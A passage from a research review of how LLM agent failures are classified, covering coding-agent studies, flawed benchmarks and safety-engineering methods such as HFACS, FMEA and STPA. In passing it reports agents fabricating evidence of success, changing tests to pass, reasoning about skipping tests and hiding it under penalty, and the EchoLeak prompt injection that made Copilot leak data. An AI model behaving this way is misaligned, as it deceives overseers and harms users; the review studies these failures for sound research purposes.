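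Some of their percentages are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, they attribute 88% of failures to output processing, rule violations and user instructions combined, and another 45% to exhausted resources. The total shouldn't exceed 100%, because each trace should have only one first failure. The counts of failures before and after the changes are safer evidence.

### Valid calls and harmless rejections

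As models improve, a schema check probably detects a smaller share of the failures that matter. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, assigned one of five labels to each failed run. Weaker models produced more malformed actions and ran out of steps more often, while wrong output was the largest category for stronger models. In *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on weather, satellite and other Earth data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a wrong-tool rate of 27.5%, compared with 97.0% for a small Qwen model. Wrong argument values remained common for every model, with rates from 69.5% to 96.8%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) found substantial progress on single-turn tool use across 27 papers, but found that success on individual subtasks doesn't reliably carry over to whole tasks.

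A well-formed call can also carry out a bad plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and most faults were wrong decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. Later calls could correctly implement such a decision and pass every check. A developer who saw only the call labels would think the agent was working well until it produced the wrong answer.

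*TRACE*, the ICML 2026 study by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, classifies failures by the agent's abilities instead. It uses runs from τ²-bench, BFCL v4, ALFWorld and ACEBench, with models ranging from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5.4 Mini. Its three categories are failures in actions and plans, in monitoring, and in evaluating the outcome, and it links them to skills such as keeping track of state and following policies. Sending `from="GBP"` would probably be an action failure, and failing to notice that the resulting amount was too high would probably be a monitoring failure. Some of the failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, whereas an error tied to one tool's argument names could not. However, somebody has to interpret the run before assigning a label.

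Call labels can also mislead by flagging errors from which the agent recovers. *Tools Fail* (2024) argues that a tool error's severity depends on its effect on the task and that harmless mistakes can be disregarded. Repetition, for example, may be harmless. Kokane and colleagues found that small models got stuck repeating the same call and often left the rest of the task undone. With the much newer Gemini 3 Flash, however, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some of that repetition was probably normal exploration, so suppressing all of it might make the agent worse.

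Ignoring every error that the agent corrects would also discard useful information, since each rejected call takes time, costs money, and may be a sign of a confusing tool description. A developer can keep the automatic label and record whether a later call succeeded. In the invoice run, the email error would then count as one wrong argument name, corrected on the next call.

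## Classifications of coding-agent failures

Some researchers classify agent failures by the stages of work in one domain. In programming, one stage is finding the bug, and an agent can fail at it by sending a valid edit command for the wrong file. Developers of coding agents already think in these stages, so they can easily act on a label such as "edited the wrong file." These categories are of little use for an agent that adds up invoices. MAST also draws on many programming traces, but none of its fourteen modes is specific to code.

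### Issue resolution

Most of these studies concern issue resolution. An issue is a user's bug report or feature request for a software project. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the developers dealt with the issue. It searches the code for the cause, edits one or more files, usually runs code to check the edit, and submits its changes as a patch.

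The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never saw. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass after the patch, which checks that it hasn't broken something else. A patch that fails any of these tests counts as a failure.

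SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software engineers reviewed in 2024. In both, the tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue.

### Finding, repairing and checking

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Tools Claude are agents, in which the model decides at each step what to do next, while Agentless is a pipeline that takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages. The tools solved similar shares of SWE-bench Verified: 53.0% for OpenHands, 50.8% for Agentless and 49.0% for Tools Claude.

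To build the taxonomy, two annotators first open-coded 50 OpenHands traces and agreed on nine preliminary categories. The main sample was 150 issues drawn at random from the 329 that at least one tool had failed to solve. Four annotators labelled these cases, with two working independently on each. They could assign several failure modes per case, and they also recorded the step at which the decisive failure emerged, its cause and its effects. The work took about 720 person-hours, including the pilot.

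The annotators labeled the failure modes and, for the two agents only, the decisive step. Agreement (κ) on these labels ranged from 0.72 to 0.77. The two original annotators settled most disagreements by discussion. The whole group discussed the cases still in dispute, fewer than 8%, and a senior researcher made the final decision. The sample required no categories beyond those in the refined pilot codebook. Liu and colleagues take this as saturation, although the sample covers only one model and one benchmark of Python projects.

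The finished taxonomy has three phases, nine categories and 25 subcategories. The table describes the categories and their main subcategories.

| Phase | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Misleading issue | The tool follows a wrong suggestion in the report to the wrong part of the code |
| | Superficial matching | It chooses a location because of a keyword, a code example or the place where an error message appeared |
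| Repair | Flawed strategy | Its patch covers only the reported case, hides the symptom or needlessly rewrites existing code |
| | Faulty implementation | Its plan is sound, but it makes a logic error, mishandles data or lacks specialist knowledge |
| | Incomplete repair | It leaves related code unchanged |
| | Issue interference | It adopts a wrong suggestion in the report about how to fix the bug |
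| Iteration and validation | Failed reproduction or verification | It cannot run its test, tests too little or misreads the result |
| | Iteration anomaly | It repeats nearly identical edits, jumps between strategies or changes a test to make it pass |
| | Context amnesia | It loses track of its goal or of its own edits |

One failure in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows why the phases are useful. The program crashed because one file passed an empty list of values to a function in another file. The tool edited the function that crashed, but the right fix was a check in the file that called it. Liu and colleagues classify this as superficial matching because the tool edited the location given in the error message. A developer could make the tool trace an error back through the calling code before it edits anything.

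The phases can also separate failures that have the same cause. If a tool follows a bad suggestion in the report, the failure counts as localization when the suggestion is about where to look and as repair when it is about what to change. One instruction to treat users' suggestions sceptically might prevent both. Liu and colleagues also grouped failures by cause, but very broadly. They attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment.

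Agentless, a pipeline, failed differently from the two agents, OpenHands and Tools Claude. Of the issues Agentless failed to solve, 51.3% involved a localization error. About half of the agents' unsolved issues involved an error in iteration and validation (49.1% for OpenHands and 51.7% for Tools Claude). This is partly because Agentless has no iterative phase in which to make errors, while an agent that finds the right file can still go wrong in many later steps. Implementing the fix remained the main bottleneck for all three tools.

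For OpenHands, the share of failures in iteration and validation rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. This suggests that the agent was more reliable at finding bugs than at working out difficult fixes. But the sample had only 20 hard issues, so a single run could change the 64% figure by five percentage points or more.

The failure profile also depends on the model. *SWE-smith* (2025) examined a 32-billion-parameter model in an agentic scaffold on the same benchmark and found that its main failure was localization. More than half of the unresolved runs hit a limit on cost or steps, often before the agent had changed any source code. A developer relying on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile would therefore have looked for this agent's main weakness in the wrong phase.

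### How a failed run develops

A phase label doesn't show how long a run had been doomed before it ended. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that use a command line, a text interface for running programs and managing files. They used Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include setting up servers and building software. As in issue resolution, a run succeeds if it passes tests, but these tests check the final state of the whole environment.

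The study combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds. Zhao and colleagues kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations, then removed 75 invalid runs. Of the remaining 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. The runs contained more than 63,000 steps in total.

For each failed run, annotators marked three steps:

- **Decisive error:** the error that determines the eventual failure, which need not be the first error in the run.
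- **Lock-in:** the point after which the agent makes no successful correction.
- **First observable sign:** the first output that reveals the problem, if there is one.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without an error message and the agent assumed it had worked. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the decisive error. By step 6, which they mark as lock-in, the agent was building the site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

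Across the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first observable sign at step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. Within a run, the agent had a median of only one step to recover between the decisive error and lock-in, even though the two medians are five steps apart. In 39% of failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in fell on the same step. The median for the first sign covers only the runs that produced one, so the apparent delay of about nine steps between the decisive error and the first sign is approximate.

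Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in describes what the agent did and does not show that recovery was impossible. In the website run, a better agent might have read the message at step 23 and moved the finished files into the repository. The run would then have had no lock-in step, even though its first 22 steps were the same.

Annotators also assigned one root cause to each decisive error.

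| Group | Root cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect: ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading: misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal: continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action: acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
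| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap: lacks knowledge of the domain or tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation: chooses a reasonable strategy but cannot carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker: an outside obstacle prevents success | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An error is epistemic if the agent already had the information it needed to avoid it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents more often misuse available information than lack ability. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations, with shares from 44% to 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one weak model.

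The classification depends on a boundary between epistemic and competence failures that is difficult to draw. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a command through `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and gets the message "sudo: not found". The agent concludes that it lacks permission, but the message means only that the program isn't installed. The paper labels this a false premise, though it also fits the paper's definition of output misreading. If the model didn't know what the message meant, the cause was a knowledge gap, and the failure would belong in the competence group instead of the epistemic one.

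The environment group is probably too small. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure problems. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of agents' behaviour, but a company that runs agents would still have to deal with those failures.

### Recovery and warning signs

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Visible warning signs appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Among runs with warning signs, agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

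After lock-in, agents gave up quickly in 18% of failed runs. In 24% they kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after lock-in. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause. The timing only weakly supports this, because an agent that fabricates a result and stops working on the problem reaches lock-in at that step by definition.

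They also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognise lock-in while a run was still in progress. The model read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, without knowing how they ended. When it judged that a run had locked in, it was right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the cases when given just the task's name. Adding the core requirements raised detection to 28.8% overall, and from 3% to 22% for agents that had ignored a requirement. Many failures apparently can't be detected from the trace alone, and a labeller also needs to know exactly what the agent was supposed to do.

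### Human labels that began as a model's draft

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run in *Failure as a Process* and cited evidence from the trace, although the paper describes the labels as manual annotation. Two people then independently read the whole run, checked the evidence and finalised every label.

The annotators' agreement was high, with κ between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. It was 0.83 for root causes and at least 0.94 for the three steps, on a weighted version of κ that treats near misses as partial agreement. These figures are higher than those of Liu and colleagues, but they don't show that the categories are clearer, because both annotators started from the same draft. If each accepted a doubtful label from it, they would agree without having judged the run independently. Measuring this effect would require some annotators to label the same runs without seeing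 the draft.

### Labels assigned by models

Other studies of coding agents used a model to assign the final labels. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced one of the first scaffolds for issue resolution, used GPT-4o to sort 248 unresolved runs of GPT-4 Turbo into nine manually defined categories. Incorrect or overly specific implementations made up 52.0% of the failures. Another 23.4% were "cascading failed edits", in which one rejected edit led to more.

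The second of these categories depends heavily on the scaffold. *SWE-agent* gave the model an editing command that rejected changes with obvious syntax errors. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Removing the syntax check cut the share of solved issues from 18.0% to 15.0%, and removing the whole editor cut it to 10.3%. A category that describes trouble with one editor may include few failures once developers replace that editor.

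In a check of the labels, GPT-4o agreed with the authors on 13 of 15 hand-labelled runs (87%). With so few runs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced a harder benchmark with longer changes across several files. To classify failures, GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each unresolved run, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one category. Deng and colleagues support this method by citing the 87% from *SWE-agent*, which came from a different judge, benchmark and set of categories. They report that 20 turns matched human judgements better than 10 or 40, but they don't give the agreement rate.

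If the decisive error typically comes within the first quarter of a run, as the findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest, a judge who starts reading at turn 31 of 50 will often see only its consequences. The timing may differ between terminal tasks and issue resolution. Still, categories such as "stuck in loop" describe how a run ended, and the reason for the loop may lie in the part the judge never read.

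The main failure categories in *SWE-Bench Pro* are wrong solutions, syntax errors, edits to the wrong file, misuse of tools, overflow of the model's context and endless loops. The mix of failures differed greatly between models. Wrong solutions made up 37% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures, while tool-use failures made up 70% of GPT-5's. All of these tool-use failures occurred in runs that ended without a submitted patch.

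This does not show that GPT-5 was bad at using tools. The published results sort runs without a patch into only three categories (tool use, long context and loops), and a run that simply reached its limit does not clearly fit any of them. Deng and colleagues limited each run in this analysis to 50 turns and two dollars, and GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks, compared with 41.8% in their main results. The paper also lists 789 failed runs for GPT-4o on a set of 731 tasks, so some of its counts are either wrong or unexplained.

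*SWE-EVO* (2025) applies the same method to longer software projects, using a model to assign one main label to each unresolved run. It presents the labels as qualitative diagnostics and leaves validation against human judgement to future work. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Who or what assigned the final labels | Labels for each failed run | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two people, with discussion of disagreements | One or more failure modes | κ of 0.72 to 0.77 |
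| Zhao and colleagues | Two people, after a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 | One root cause and three steps | κ of 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *SWE-agent* | GPT-4o | One category | 87% on 15 runs |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5 | One category | The figure from *SWE-agent* |
| *SWE-EVO* | A language model | One main category | None |

Two more recent methods rely less on a model's judgment. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) labels the phases of a run automatically by mapping each tool to a kind of work, and can process thousands of runs. These labels can show that an agent was editing, but someone still has to judge whether the edit was right. *LoLBench* (2026) has 24 failure modes in seven phases. Fixed rules detect 18 of the modes, and a model judges the other six, which concern the agent's planning and its understanding of the requirements. The model has to cite steps from the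 run and is not told whether the run succeeded, which keeps it from inventing a planning error to explain a bad result.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

All these classifications start from runs that a benchmark has marked as failures. If the tests are wrong, an annotator may look for a mistake that the agent never made.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI selected them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw that they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

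- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the issue never requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

One narrow test concerned Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for a diagram tool to read type annotations, and the developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. One overly wide test came from a SymPy change that resolved three issues, although the agent received the text of only one. In both cases, an annotator who compared the agent's patch with the developers' fix would probably record an incomplete repair, even if the patch fully resolved the issue the agent was given.

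OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have flaws, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the unaudited ones may include more. Flawed problems matter more in a sample of failures. If at least one of the tools Liu and colleagues studied failed on each of the 82, flawed problems make up about a quarter of the 329 issues from which they drew their sample. Some of the tools' patches for these problems were surely wrong as well, so this is not an estimate of how many labels are mistaken. But the taxonomy has no category for a flawed task, so an annotator who met one would have had to attribute the failure to the tool.

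*SWE-Bench Pro* was meant to reduce the number of valid solutions that tests reject. Deng and colleagues had people review the tests and add requirements to each task, including the function names that the tests use. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which they attribute to tests rejecting valid alternatives.

OpenAI at first recommended the new benchmark as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this human review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the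 tasks are broken. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

The two estimates need not conflict, because OpenAI's definition of "broken" also covers tests that are too lenient. The human reviewers selected low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. A study of failures leaves out these incomplete fixes because they count as passes. A taxonomy built from failed runs can therefore omit faulty patches as well as include correct ones.

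Another of OpenAI's categories, the misleading prompt, overlaps with a failure mode in the issue-solving taxonomy. When a bug report recommends the wrong fix and the agent follows it, Liu and colleagues blame the agent for not diagnosing the problem independently. OpenAI would call the task broken if the prompt points models towards the wrong behaviour. Both positions are defensible, because real bug reports often contain bad advice that a good programmer checks, but the report also serves as the agent's instructions. An annotator has to decide whether the code contained enough evidence for the agent to reject the advice.

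Flawed tasks become a larger share of the failures as models improve. GPT-5 failed 541 tasks in the analysis by Deng and colleagues, so broken tasks could explain fewer than half of its failures, even at the higher count of 249. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public set later reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures, fewer than either count of broken tasks. Models evidently pass some broken tasks, because the tests are lenient or because the models guess or have memorized what the tests require. Even so, flawed tasks could cause a large part of the remaining failures, and a new taxonomy based on those runs would then mainly describe the benchmark's defects.

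Annotators can guard against this by checking the task before they label the agent's failure, as τ-bench did when it set aside four failures caused by faulty instructions. Checking coding tasks takes a lot of work. OpenAI's second audit had five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 separate reviews, and the engineers agreed with the agents' choice of flaw category in only 74% of cases.

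## Human-error and safety-engineering classifications applied to agents

A wrong test or a misleading bug report can make an agent fail, but a label that describes only the agent's behaviour will miss that cause. Accident investigators have long had the same problem with people. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on human factors in surgery, points out that an overbooked operating list can lead a team to cut corners and later make an error. Some researchers therefore want to describe agent failures with concepts from the study of human error and from safety engineering. Aviation and other hazardous industries have used such concepts for decades, but their use on agents is recent, and much of that work consists of proposals and analyses of hypothetical systems.

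### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished mistakes, where the plan is bad however well the person carries it out, from slips and lapses, where the plan is good but the action goes wrong. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a slip as an error in a physical action, such as typing the wrong number, and a lapse as a mental error, usually a failure of memory. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Many violations are well intended. For example, a surgeon who keeps operating despite knowing about a hole in a glove may want to finish the operation.

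The engineer Jens Rasmussen classified behaviour by how much thought it takes. People perform skill-based actions, such as changing gear, with little conscious attention. At the rule-based level they apply a known rule to a familiar situation, and at the knowledge-based level they have to think through an unfamiliar one. James Reason combined these levels with his own scheme. He classed slips and lapses as skill-based errors, and mistakes as either rule-based or knowledge-based. The examples in the table are invented.

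| Class | Example in an agent that handles invoices |
|---|---|
| Slip (skill-based) | It plans to convert 300 dollars but enters 30 in the call |
| Lapse (skill-based) | It notes that it must convert the dollars, reads two more files and never does so |
| Rule-based mistake | It subtracts the usual discount for early payment, although the deadline has passed |
| Knowledge-based mistake | It meets an unfamiliar document, a credit note, and wrongly concludes that the company owes the money |
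| Violation | It notes that large totals need approval but sends the email without asking |

The distinctions matter for prevention. A prompt to confirm the amount might catch a slip, but somebody who believes in a bad plan will probably confirm it.

*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* applied these classes to errors that nurses reported. It counted 16 slips and lapses, four knowledge-based mistakes, one rule-based mistake and one violation. Four other events did not fit any class because a different member of staff was more prominently involved.

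### Stated plans and intentions

One nurse in that study gave a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. The nurse explained that the patient had only just changed drugs and that the nurse, while busy, had followed the old prescription. The error counts as a slip or lapse because of this explanation. The ward's records alone would fit a mistake equally well, such as the nurse believing that the two drugs were interchangeable.

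The plan that a model writes in its trace before it acts is a weaker substitute for such an account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, warn that this written reasoning does not always match the process behind the action. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested models that are now several generations old. If the plan is to convert 300 dollars but the tool call contains 30, the error is a slip only if the plan guided the call. MAST's "reasoning-action mismatch" category covers the same contradiction without assuming that the plan guided the call.

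Written reasoning can still be informative. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a strategy for cheating by skipping tests. They also report that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. An annotator can therefore give more weight to a stated intention to break a rule than to the absence of such a statement.

Violations are the hardest class to apply to agents. An agent that skips an approval step may have forgotten the rule, misunderstood when it applies, or disregarded it, and Reason's scheme would put these in three different classes. In their study of terminal agents, Zhao and colleagues avoided having to distinguish two of these cases by using a single category, "specification neglect", for requirements that the agent either ignored or forgot.

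*Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, notes that Rasmussen's levels were meant for detailed observation of experienced professionals, who have well-established rules to follow. Whether an action is routine for a language model depends on the model's training, which annotators can rarely examine. The same paper argues that researchers would have to test whether Reason's classes can be applied reliably to finished spreadsheets, since planning errors may leave little evidence there. A trace preserves much more of the work than a spreadsheet does, but researchers would still need to test the classes on traces.

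*OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's scheme in the opposite direction, to help machines interpret people's departures from an expected task. For agents' own errors, the most defensible part of the scheme is probably the split between planning and execution, provided that annotators define it by the text. An action that contradicts the last stated plan would be an execution error, and one that follows a bad plan would be a planning error. Annotators could then label the trace without making claims about what the agent intended.

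### From the act to the organisation

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) report that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. They developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) because most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, which made it hard to work out what to change. HFACS has four levels, from the act itself up to the organisation. The table applies them to the invoice run.

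| Level | Covers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations that lead directly to the outcome | The agent adds dollars to euros |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Equipment, surroundings, communication and the state of the staff | The agent has no exchange-rate tool |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or badly planned work | A manager lets the agent send totals that nobody checks |
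| Organisational influences | The organisation's processes and policies | The company gives agents access to email without testing them first |

All four findings can be true of the same run, so an investigator doesn't have to choose between blaming the agent and blaming the company. The two upper levels transfer to agents most easily because they describe people and organisations. The lower levels fit less well. The version of HFACS in *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* divides unsafe acts into skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and two kinds of violation, which again raises the problem of intention. Its preconditions include a worker's fitness for duty, which has no obvious counterpart in an agent.

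Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a precedent but use three categories of their own. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the scaffold and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to the situation: how the user defined the task, which tools were available, and what information the agent could reach. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and are errors in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

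Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind. In one of their examples, a coding agent has to add card payments to a web application. It could overlook a payment route that already exists in the code (observation) or fail to realise that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding). It could also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (execution). As with module labels, a trace may not show whether the agent overlooked something or misunderstood it.

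### What an investigator needs

A trace of the model's messages is often not enough to distinguish between these factors. Suppose the file-reading tool in the invoice run had returned "300 US dollars", but a fault in the scaffold had removed the currency before the text reached the model. The error would look like a failure of observation, although the model never received the currency. An investigator could discover this only from a log of what each software component received and passed on.

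Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffold component, including the model's written reasoning, with timestamps.
- **System documentation:** the exact version of the system, its settings and a log of changes to its training and scaffold.
- **Tool information:** the version of each tool, the agent's permissions, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

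They suggest that an incident report could contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators who request them. This works only while the developer still has the logs. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage.

Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on one real case, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They used public information to identify a scaffold that failed to filter the email (a system factor) and an inbox that an attacker could send messages to (a contextual factor). They could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's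 requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The case supports their argument for better records, but one incomplete analysis cannot show whether different investigators would assign the same factors.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

HFACS and the incident framework start from something that has already happened. Failure mode and effects analysis, which Microsoft's red team used for its taxonomy, starts from a list of things that could go wrong. In its usual form, analysts rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). They multiply the ratings:

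risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Here is one row for the invoice agent. The ratings are invented and use the scales from *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applied the method to exams.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds amounts in different currencies | The accounts department records a wrong total | 6 (significant) | 5 (low) | 6 (low chance of detection) | 180 |

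The developer could make the calculator reject sums of amounts in different currencies. Detection would then be almost certain (a rating of 1), and the product would fall to 30.

The usual objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that a 4 ranks above a 2 but isn't twice as much, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* notes that different ratings can also produce the same number for very different risks. If the agent might email the whole payroll to an outsider, a team could rate severity at 10, occurrence at 2 and detection at 9. The product is again 180, although most companies would want to prevent the leak first. If the team had labelled the worst severity 20 instead of 10, the order of the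 ratings would be the same, but the leak would score 360.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted the method to sort findings from actual runs. Their test system carried out an audit procedure that looks for liabilities missing from a company's accounts. It made 220 runs on 120 bundles of synthetic documents with controlled errors. They assessed severity, probability and exposure. Exposure, which replaced detection, covers how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They defined four severity levels and required human review for the top two.

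Fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automated monitoring and 243 to a person, so people had to investigate only about one finding in 43. That ratio doesn't show that the rules chose the right findings. The monitors could not distinguish documents with inserted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to defects in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid the smaller errors. Four of the five authors work for one company, Reins AI, and the paper reports no data from systems in use.

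*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader scheme that links failures in data, models, tools and organisations to their causes, warning signs and controls, and adds planning and action failures for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to rate the severity of errors in real agent traces from 0 to 10, but it does not supply the other two ratings.

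### Control actions and their timing

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, over failure mode and effects analysis. They rejected the latter because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to problems in how components interact. Perrow's work on accidents raised the same concern.

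An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams the controllers (the people or programs that direct a process), their control actions, and the feedback they receive. Next, the analyst identifies how each control action could be unsafe and, finally, the scenarios that could cause those unsafe actions.

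Suppose the invoice agent can also put a hold on payments to a supplier. The accounts manager controls the agent, and the agent controls the payment system, which reports back on each payment's status. The loss to prevent is money wrongly paid or withheld. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the four standard ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the hold.

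| The control action is | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent finds a wrong total but places no hold |
| Provided when it is unsafe | It holds payments to a caterer whose invoices are correct |
| Too early or too late | It places the hold after the money has gone |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It lifts the hold before anyone has corrected the total, or leaves it on for weeks afterwards |

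A late hold may not be the agent's fault. If the payment system updates its status only once an hour, the agent might act immediately on the latest report and still place the hold too late to stop the payment. The agent and the payment system would both have worked as designed, and the remedy would be more frequent updates. An annotator who saw only the agent's trace might label the late hold an error of judgement.

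STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own code. The controllers were an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning arrives late. They also used functional resonance analysis to look for harm that arises from normal variation without any distinct failure. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

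These scenarios are hypotheses about what could happen at such a company, since they are based on public documents and were generated with help from a language model. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a user's medical treatment and discloses the treatment in an email to colleagues. The researchers identify what each affected person values, turn those values into possible losses, and derive rules for tool calls, instead of using the four-way list. One rule blocks any email that contains data private to someone other than the recipient. Another requires an email to every attendee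 after a change.

To check the rules, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is stronger evidence than a test on a few examples, but the result holds only for the model, which assumes that every piece of data has the right privacy label. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

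*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform hazard analysis. It treated the language model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it found included unlogged model calls and reports sent with unresolved validation errors. Although the tool is real, the analysis identifies possible failures and doesn't classify observed ones.

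### The Gradient Institute's multi-agent failure modes

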